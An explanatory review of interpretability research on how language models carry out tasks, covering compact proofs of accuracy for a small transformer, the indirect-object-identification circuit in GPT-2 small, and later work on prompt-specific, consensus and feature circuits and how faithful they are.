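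The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through every combination of largest, last and repeated number by using the finding that attention grows with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number in the list. They treat all numbers at least a chosen distance below the largest as one block and assume the worst member of the block. They count a list as wrong if it contains a smaller number closer to the largest than that. At this size, the sub-cubic proof needs a sixteenth of the cubic proof's computation, but the accuracy it proves is another 25 percentage points lower. The saving in computation grows with the vocabulary. For lists of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 128, it is a factor of about 128, with proven accuracies of 88.2% for the cubic proof and 62.2% for the sub-cubic one.

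The bound depends heavily on how the analyst combines separate worst cases. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of f + g, where both quantities depend on the same number in the list. For one value of that number f is 0 and g is 10, and for another f is 10 and g is 0, so the true minimum is 10. Minimising f and g separately gives 0, because it combines values of f and g that cannot occur together. If the analyst first takes the average of g for each value of the shared number, subtracts it from g and adds it to f, the separate minimums again sum to 10. This rearrangement raises the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

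Gross and colleagues also reused their strategies on 604 models with longer lists or a larger vocabulary. For lists of 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. They estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as were used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding tend to give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that a shorter proof discards more detail, however good the explanation behind it. Among proofs of the same kind, they found the opposite pattern. One family of proofs assumes that attention depends only on the size of the number, and its bounds were tighter for models where this assumption was closer to true. The trend was clearest for one strategy, where it accounted for about 41% of the variation between models.

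### Structureless error

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is noise in the weights. The raw attention weights come from a product of four matrices. One component, which grows with the size of the number, makes up almost all of this product and is about 620 times as large as the next. To verify this without computing the whole product, an analyst can replace each matrix with a simple approximation and bound the error. Each error is small and looks random, but without knowing how the errors combine, the analyst has to assume that they reinforce one another at every step. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

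The model's vectors have 32 entries, so each multiplication adds up 32 terms. If the terms have size 1 and random signs, their sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, in size. If all the signs agree, the sum is 32 in size, which is √32 times as large. A product of four matrices involves three such sums in succession, so the worst case is about (√32)³, or 181, times the typical one.

Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors stay small, but the shorter proof is meant to avoid this computation. Techniques that limit the effect of these errors help only partly. In the table, the bound falls from 67.5% to 31.6% when the proof uses less computation for attention. Gross and colleagues call the problem compounding structureless error and speculate that in many networks there is no short, human-interpretable reason why such errors do not build up from layer to layer.

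### Proofs for other models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a square. In one example, a proof based on an earlier explanation guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%, while a proof based on a fuller explanation guaranteed 100%. The fuller explanation also gave informative bounds for most of the other trained networks. Proofs can help an analyst choose between explanations of the same network, although a higher bound does not rule out a third explanation that would do as well.

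The Max-of-K model had no MLP block. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP block of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They found that the block approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. The exact area is largest for the correct answer. Because the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, an analyst can calculate a maximum error for each rectangle from its width and position, without running the network.

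This gave Yip and colleagues guaranteed upper limits on the relative error of between 0.48 and 0.70 for the model's four frequencies. They tried every input and found that the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The limits are informative, since any limit below 1 rules out some behaviour, but they are more than ten times too large. The errors partly cancel where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap beside it, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much. The explanation is probably right, as it predicts the block's output to within a few per cent, but they could prove only a much weaker claim.

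People had to work out these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one from a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe a model's activity in many layers with a single set of features. The proof carries an error limit from layer to layer:

limit after layer l = K(l) × limit after layer l − 1 + new error in layer l

K(l) is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the limit on the total error would be 0.15 after four layers and above 10 after ten. For current crosscoders, the limits on a full language model are too large to guarantee anything, but they are still informative within a single MLP layer.

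Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the feature activity there on average. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% and barely reduced how well the crosscoder described the model. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This suggests that researchers can train their tools to produce explanations that are easier to combine, although it does not yet make the full proof work.

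*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses automatic verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Its experiments are on vision models, and a circuit and model that agree can both be wrong.

### Whether a loose bound means poor understanding

A model that is almost always right can have a guarantee near zero because the proof must allow for combinations of errors that never actually occur. A natural objection is that worst-case proof is too strict a standard for a noisy network, and that a weak bound is little evidence of how well anyone understands the network.

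Gross and colleagues reply that it is hard to prove things about networks because it is hard to understand them. They offer proof as a way to measure the quality of an explanation and do not claim to be able to certify large models. They expect bounds to improve as explanations do. The jump from 0% to 100% in the group-operation example supports this, as does their work on the copying part of the Max-of-K model. They could not shorten that part of the proof much, which they attribute partly to not fully understanding how the weights do the copying.

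The reply is less convincing for structureless error. If there is no short reason why the errors fail to line up, better understanding will not tighten the bound. Gross and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones, as ARC's estimates do. But that would give up an advantage of proof. Because the cubic proof certifies separate groups of lists, an analyst can recalculate the guarantee for any other mix of inputs, including one that an adversary has picked to make the model fail. An estimate of average accuracy on random lists gives no guarantee for those other mixes.

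## One sentence-completion task in GPT-2, from one circuit to several

The Max-of-K transformer has one attention head and performs one task. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across 12 layers, and it learned to continue many kinds of ordinary text. Researchers who want to explain its behaviour usually pick a narrow task and use ablation and patching to find the parts of the model that perform it.

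Indirect object identification has become a standard task for this work. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" mentions two people and then repeats the giver's name, so the next word should be "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56 logits, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

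*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task. Accuracy depends on the prompts and on what counts as success. Ranking the right name above another name is easier than ranking it above all other tokens. In the 2022 data, the right name had an average probability of 49%.

### How the 2022 circuit picks the name

Wang and colleagues compared each prompt with a version that has three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing indicates which one should come next. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. An average over the original prompts would still have carried the information that one name is repeated, which the task requires.

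They then worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each stage they used path patching, which copies a head's output from the three-name run only along its direct routes to a chosen target. This excludes the head's influence through other heads. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

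| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this word |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the subject |
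| Name movers | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | "to" | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Together, the first five classes find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the one that is left. The negative name movers work against this process, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

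Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from both the name "John" and the position where it first appeared, and that the position matters more. They tested this by varying one without the other. Giving the duplicate-token and induction heads the wrong position caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while giving them a different name in the same position caused less than 8%.

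The circuit contains only attention heads, and all the MLP blocks stay in place when it runs. Removing any one MLP block except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore doesn't explain what the MLP blocks contribute.

### Backup heads and the 87% score

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the right name's lead over the wrong one was 0.46 logits smaller than in the full model. They report that the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

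Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They added the eight with the largest direct effect to the circuit. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while the others did various things, such as copying the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The name movers and backups form an OR, meaning that either group can do the copying, so removing the name movers alone hides how much they matter.

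Faithfulness alone does not show whether a circuit includes such backups. A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 logits of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. The simpler circuit failed this test when they removed whole classes or random sets of heads. The 26-head circuit passed, until they searched for the sets that would make it differ most from the model. For some of these sets, the difference reached up to 3.09 logits, nearly as much as the whole original lead, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

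The 87% also depends on the ablation method. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives the same circuit an average lead of 4.11 logits, against 3.55 for the full model, or 116%. Its tests replace the heads outside a circuit with their values on corrupted prompts instead of with averages. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but either result alone would mislead a reader about how the circuit compares with the model. A faithful circuit should match the model, and this one overshoots it by 0.56 logits, so a score above 100% is not a better result.

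Both scores compare averages, which can hide opposite errors on different prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) proposes judging this circuit and two others by the inputs on which their next-token probabilities differ most from the model's. It argues that nobody truly understands a model if the circuit behaves differently from it on some fraction of the inputs.

Counting how often the circuit and the model pick the same name has a similar weakness. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 prompts, and the model picks the wrong name on only 640 of them. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on 98.9% of the prompts without reproducing any of the model's mistakes.

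The 2022 circuit did help Wang and colleagues find prompts on which the model fails. If the model relies on which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompts, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also found that in these prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", a behaviour their analysis does not cover.

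### Tracing each prompt from a single run

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts, which can blend different mechanisms into one. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, refines an earlier one called attention-causal communication. For each attention head, it looks for the earlier parts of the model that made the head attend where it did.

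A head's attention score for a pair of positions, before softmax, is

score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s)

where x(d) is the vector at the position doing the attending, x(s) the vector at the position it attends to, and Ω a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into separate pairs of directions, 64 of them in GPT-2 small. Each vector is itself a sum of what earlier parts have written into the residual stream. The score is therefore a sum of small contributions, one for each earlier part and direction, and Franco and colleagues call what a part writes in one of these directions a signal.

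ACC++ removes signals, most influential first, until the head's attention weight on the position falls below a threshold. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens and gives "Mary" a score of 4 and each of the others 0. Softmax turns these scores into an attention weight of 0.86 for "Mary". If three signals contribute 2.5, 1 and 0.5 to the score, removing the first lowers the weight to 0.33, and removing the second as well lowers it to 0.155. For this task, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens, or 0.25 in the example, so ACC++ stops after the second removal and selects those two signals.

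The full trace starts from the model components that directly raise the logit of the correct name. For each attention head among them, ACC++ finds the signals behind its attention, then moves on to the heads that produced those signals, and repeats this until no earlier attention is left to explain. A signal can affect the scores of several tokens at once, which ACC++ accounts for in its ranking.

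These are what-if scenarios, but ACC++ calculates them from the saved values of one run, without a second prompt or a rerun of the model. Each one therefore shows how a signal affects one attention weight, with the rest of the run held fixed, not how it affects the answer. Franco and colleagues checked the effect on the answer separately. Removing or boosting the selected signals changed task performance substantially, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects.

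They set the threshold by hand, after plotting the attention weights in their models and looking for the point that separates strong attention from the rest. If they had used 1.5 instead of 2.5, the threshold in the example would be 0.15 and all three signals would count. Removing the first and third signals also lowers the weight below the original threshold, to 0.23, so the selected set is not the only one that would work.

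### Clusters that differ from model to model

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings, with 100 prompts for each wording in each of two name orders. In one order the right answer comes first, as in "Mary and John … John", and in the other the subject comes first, as in "John and Mary … John". They ran the prompts through GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (similar in size and design) and the larger Gemma-2 2B, and traced a circuit for every prompt that each model got right.

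The distance between two circuits was the share of their combined connections that occurred in only one of them, with each connection listed along with the direction it uses. For example, two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, have 140 different connections between them. Of these, 80 occur in only one circuit, so the distance is 80/140, or about 0.57. An algorithm then grouped circuits that were close together.

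In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two clear clusters, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they form more clusters, which follow the prompts' wording, with little sign of a consistent split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither pattern is clear, and circuits for prompts with the same template are hardly more alike than circuits for prompts in general. Earlier work found that the circuit for a task can change with the sample of prompts. Franco and colleagues suggest that part of this instability comes from mixing prompts that a model handles differently.

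Separate clusters can still reflect a largely shared mechanism, with small adjustments for wording. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for prompts about people "working at" a place with one for people "commuting to" a place. Most heads in one circuit had a close match in the other, usually the same head with a similar signal. One difference came from the extra "to" in the second wording, where a head marks the final "to" as the one that introduces the recipient.

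### The same head with different incoming signals

The difference between the two clusters in GPT-2 small seems more substantial. Franco and colleagues represented each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in it, then compared the signals that each head receives in the two circuits. Some heads receive nearly the same signals in both, such as (5,9), which is head 9 in layer 5 counting from zero. In other cases, a head in the first circuit receives much the same signal as a different head in the second.

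Head (9,9), one of the three name movers from 2022, attends to the right name and copies it in both name orders, but the signals that lead it there differ between the two orders. Franco and colleagues measured the similarity of these signals on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). It was negative for the signals at the final "to" and near zero for those at the name.

Labels written by a language model suggest what the signals mean. The representative prompt with the subject first is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in parallel pair". Head (8,6), an S-inhibition head in the 2022 circuit, writes a matching signal at "to", which leads head (9,9) to attend to "Kelly". In the other order, the correct name comes first, so it cannot be the second item, and the signals in that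 circuit have vaguer labels about sequences and parallel structures. Both accounts fit the 2022 finding that position matters more than the name itself.

The account of (9,9) is still tentative. It rests on one circuit per cluster, and another language model, Claude, helped reduce the traced graphs to a readable summary. The label "second item" also comes from text quite unlike the prompts. Franco and colleagues list ten passages that strongly activate one such signal, and nearly all are computer code or mathematical formulas containing pairs such as x and y. The same signal may plausibly mark the second of two names, but there is better evidence that the incoming signals differ than for what they mean.

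### How much the automatic labels explain

For the (9,9) comparison, Franco and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was too expensive for labelling every signal. They labelled the signals from 100 prompts, more than 13,000 in each model, with a cheaper automatic procedure. One language model receives the 40 passages that most strongly activate a signal and writes a short description. A second model receives 20 of these passages mixed with 20 random ones and picks out those that fit the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the second model picks significantly more of the strongly activating passages than of the random ones, after correcting for the number of signals tested.

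By this test, 63% of the signals are interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient. If the judge accepts 17 of the 20 strong passages and 9 of the 20 random ones, the result is statistically significant, with about a 1% probability of arising by chance, even though the description also fits nearly half of the random text. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, compared with 50% for guessing. Franco and colleagues say that the test is meant to separate signal from noise and doesn't fully measure the quality of a label. The percentages are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many signals have a good explanation in words, at least with these labelling models. The share is also lowest in the largest of the three models, which is discouraging for explaining much larger models this way.

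### One circuit or several

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Franco and colleagues conclude that there is no single circuit for the task in any of the three models. The abstract of the later version, listed for ICML 2026 as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, makes the more cautious claim that the circuits form well-defined clusters and that heads receive systematically different signals from one cluster to another.

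The evidence supports the later wording better. The clusters are sharpest when the comparison includes the direction of each signal, and weaker when it covers only which parts are present or connected. In GPT-2 small, the representative circuits for both name orders contain heads (7,9), (8,6), (8,10), (9,9) and (10,0), all of which Wang and colleagues had already classed as S-inhibition heads or name movers. One circuit is still a fair description of the core of the mechanism at the level of heads, but it leaves out a difference in signals between the name orders. The two clusters could also be described as branches of a single larger circuit, with the name order determining which branch is active, and clustering cannot show which description is better.

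Results in several languages follow the same pattern. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in Gemma-2 2B and a multilingual model, mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed by language. In Gemma-2 2B, more closely related languages had more similar circuits, although this comparison covers only six pairs of languages.

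Like the 2022 analysis, ACC++ does not explain the MLP blocks. It traces the causes of attention, so an MLP block can appear in a circuit as the source of a signal, but it does not trace the computation back through the block. In one of the representative prompts for GPT-2 small, five MLP blocks mark "Justin" as a proper noun, but the trace does not show how.

The prompts also come from fixed templates for one task, so they don't show how consistent circuits are on other tasks. Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that each model got right, so their clusters cannot explain why GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name.

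## Circuits from thousands of single examples

Franco and colleagues traced thousands of circuits for one task. A harder test is to find a circuit for every example of several tasks, combine the circuits within each task, and check whether the combined circuit describes that task better than it describes the others. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They used 1,000 examples per task and five main models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion weights each.

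### From single examples to a consensus circuit

Patching every part of a model separately on thousands of examples would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects of all the patches at once. They paired each example with a slightly altered one that has a different answer. They then multiplied the difference in each part's value between the two inputs by how sensitive the right answer's log-probability is to that value.

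They measured this sensitivity with two methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages it over several points between the two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) calculates it with modified rules for passing credit back from layer to layer. In the main results, an example's circuit consists of the 10% of parts with the highest scores.

Li and Subramani ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

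A task's consensus circuit contains every part that appears in at least a share P of its single-example circuits. Reuse measures how much of a typical single-example circuit the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse(P) = average over examples of (parts in both circuits ÷ parts in the example's circuit)

Here is the calculation for a toy task with three examples.

| Example | Its circuit | Covered at P = 50% | Covered at P = 100% |
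|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C (75%) | A, B (50%) |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | A, B, C (75%) | A, B (50%) |
| 3 | A, B, F, G | A, B (50%) | A, B (50%) |
| Reuse | | 67% | 50% |

At P = 50%, a part must appear in at least two of the three circuits, so the consensus circuit is A, B and C. At P = 100% it is only A and B.

High reuse shows that a circuit is consistent, but not that it matters. Li and Subramani therefore set all the parts of each consensus circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same types.

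A circuit can also matter to its task without being specific to it. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without one of the others, the gap is 2 points.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

The table gives the results at P = 50%. The extra loss is relative to removing random parts, as a share of the model's original accuracy.

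| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average extra loss | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task, but they contain almost none of a typical example's circuit. Replacing the removed parts with their average values instead of zero gave the same pattern.

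Much of the result for heads and blocks comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them, and each single-example circuit is limited to 24 parts. With EAP-IG, an average of 20 to 24 of those parts are MLP blocks, depending on the task. Such circuits are almost certain to overlap, and removing nearly all the MLP blocks would severely impair a model on any task.

RelP selects fewer MLP blocks. Its circuits have specificity gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three models. But removing the RelP circuits from those three models did only slightly more damage than removing random parts, so there was little effect that could have been task-specific.

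In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. It seems to have a general role that many tasks require. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise. If so, the shared parts are worth studying for their own sake.

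They also tested the parts that belong to one task's circuit but not to another's. Removing these parts usually hurt the other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit they came from, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its parts were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

The two methods often identify different parts as important. For the same task, their consensus circuits of heads and blocks have an average overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the parts found in at least one circuit are in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, so switching methods changes an EAP-IG circuit more than switching tasks does.

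### A good score from a mixture of mechanisms

Combining examples can also hide differences between them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed examples of two tasks and looked for a single circuit. One of their mixtures combined addition with entity binding, in which a model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then completes "Box D contains the". They measured faithfulness as

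faithfulness = (circuit's lead − baseline lead) ÷ (full model's lead − baseline lead)

The lead is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to an altered prompt. The baseline is the lead when every connection carries its value from the altered prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline. The table shows the scores for circuits containing 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

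| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the one for entity binding, 15% only in the one for addition, and 2% in neither. It is mostly two circuits put together, which we can't tell from its high faithfulness.

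The same thing could happen unnoticed within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues consider the 7 pairs their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. A pair that transfers in only one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other.

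### Grouping the examples first

To separate mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts examples into groups and then finds a circuit for each group with an existing method. In the version they tested, they use EAP-IG to score each connection on each example. For each example, they find the smallest set of connections that makes up 99% of the total score, and record only whether each connection is in that set. They then compress this record to 20 numbers and use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar numbers.

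This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. Every group contained examples of only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, the algorithm divided a mixture into four groups of indirect object identification examples and three of sequence completion examples, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. The circuits for one task scored near zero on almost all examples of the other.

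Within a task, the method worked best where the variants differed most. In the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, at least 87% of examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The groups' circuits also divided by variant, clearly in four of these pairs and more weakly in a fifth. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

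In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the number of variants, because the algorithm split the examples too finely when it set the number itself. An analyst with an unlabelled dataset would not know the number of variants. The groups also depend on accurate EAP-IG scores, which correlated only weakly (0.36) with RelP scores in Li and Subramani's experiments. Rai and colleagues sensibly treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

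### Different circuits that do the same thing

The model may be using the same mechanism for two groups even when they yield different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for a second circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 while penalising the reuse of connections from the first. Each circuit contains less than 4% of the model's connections. With all connections outside either circuit set to zero, the model still gives the right name a higher probability than the other name on every test prompt. Of the 2,351 connections that appear in at least one of the two circuits, only 96 (4.1%) appear in both.

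They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out a task, not the mechanism behind it. However, their accuracy test is lenient because the right name only has to score higher than one other name. They even found a circuit for the task with just three connections. A search that can choose freely among tens of thousands of connections may find combinations that pass this test without reflecting how the full model normally works.

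Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested more directly whether different circuits perform different computations. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models, using rare tokens for some circuits and common ones for others. The circuits differed with token frequency, and even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency produced different circuits. But connections specific to one frequency also helped the models copy tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

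The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. This supports Rai and colleagues' approach of testing each circuit on the other variant's examples, which is more informative than comparing lists of connections.

The result of such a test can depend on which connections are kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected part, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can make the circuit seem to work as described when it does not.

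### A circuit for a single question

An analyst can avoid the problem of combining examples by explaining one answer at a time. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to individual multiple-choice questions from nine subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions. Circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections (1.3%) recovered on average about 60% of its performance on a question.

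This does not mean that the circuits answer 60% of the questions correctly. For each question, Wu and Barez calculate

score = 1 − |model's lead − circuit's lead| ÷ |model's lead − model's lead on an altered question|

and count negative results as zero. The lead is the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the three wrong ones. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on the real question and 1 on the altered one. A circuit with a lead of 2.8 misses by 1.2 out of a possible 3, so it scores 0.6. A circuit with a lead of 5.2 also scores 0.6, whereas Rai and colleagues' formula would give it 1.4. The score penalises overshooting the model as much as falling short of it.

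The altered version replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeps the four options. The score therefore measures how well the circuit explains the effect of the question's text. Anything the model does with the options alone, such as favouring a particular letter, happens in both versions, so the circuit need not explain it. Random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on average, which is a better baseline for the 0.6 than zero.

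The method for finding the circuits also affects the result. Circuits found with EAP-IG alone needed about 200,000 connections, more than half of the model, to reach 0.6. Wu and Barez therefore had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write nine paraphrases of each question. They found a circuit for each of the ten wordings, tested all ten on the original question, and kept the best.

Choosing the best of ten circuits by the reported score raises that score somewhat, but this cannot explain most of the improvement, because the best of ten random circuits of the same size scored only about 0.2 on the astronomy questions. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 connections, or 0.3% of the total, reached 0.4.

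There is some evidence that the score measures something useful. Wu and Barez tested 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun. Removing the gender-related features in each prompt's highest-scoring circuit reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring circuit.

However, explaining a thousand questions this way produces a thousand circuits without showing what they have in common. The large differences between paraphrases also indicate that single-example circuits are noisy. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, single-prompt circuits with 1,000 connections recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size based on scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65%. Averaging can blend different mechanisms, but it also removes noise.

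### Whether features are a better unit

A defender of circuits could reply that Li and Subramani's results show a problem with the choice of parts, not with the idea of circuits. An MLP block performs many functions, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Features learned from the model's activity might be better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activity vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers can often describe these features in words.

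Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using EAP-IG and about 16,000 features for each of 26 layers. Feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits, with average reuse of 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Reuse for heads and MLP blocks was at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

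The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, but feature circuits used about a tenth as many units, 226 on average compared with 2,242. A dictionary four times as large did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the reply, but it comes from one model, and at one layer the features missed 53% of the variation in the activity. Noise in the single-example circuits may also have lowered the measured reuse.

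The results for indirect object identification suggest another explanation. The consensus circuit for this task has 256 features, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence's template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

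That could happen even if the model followed the same rule every time. If one feature stands for "Mary" and another for "Anna", a rule that copies the unrepeated name will use different features for different names, and reuse will be low. Low reuse of features is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a common procedure. Li and Subramani raise the possibility of redefining a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input. Such a definition would have to specify how the circuit varies, for example that the name feature changes with the name, and a list of shared parts doesn't contain that information.

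## Claude 3.5 Haiku examined one prompt at a time

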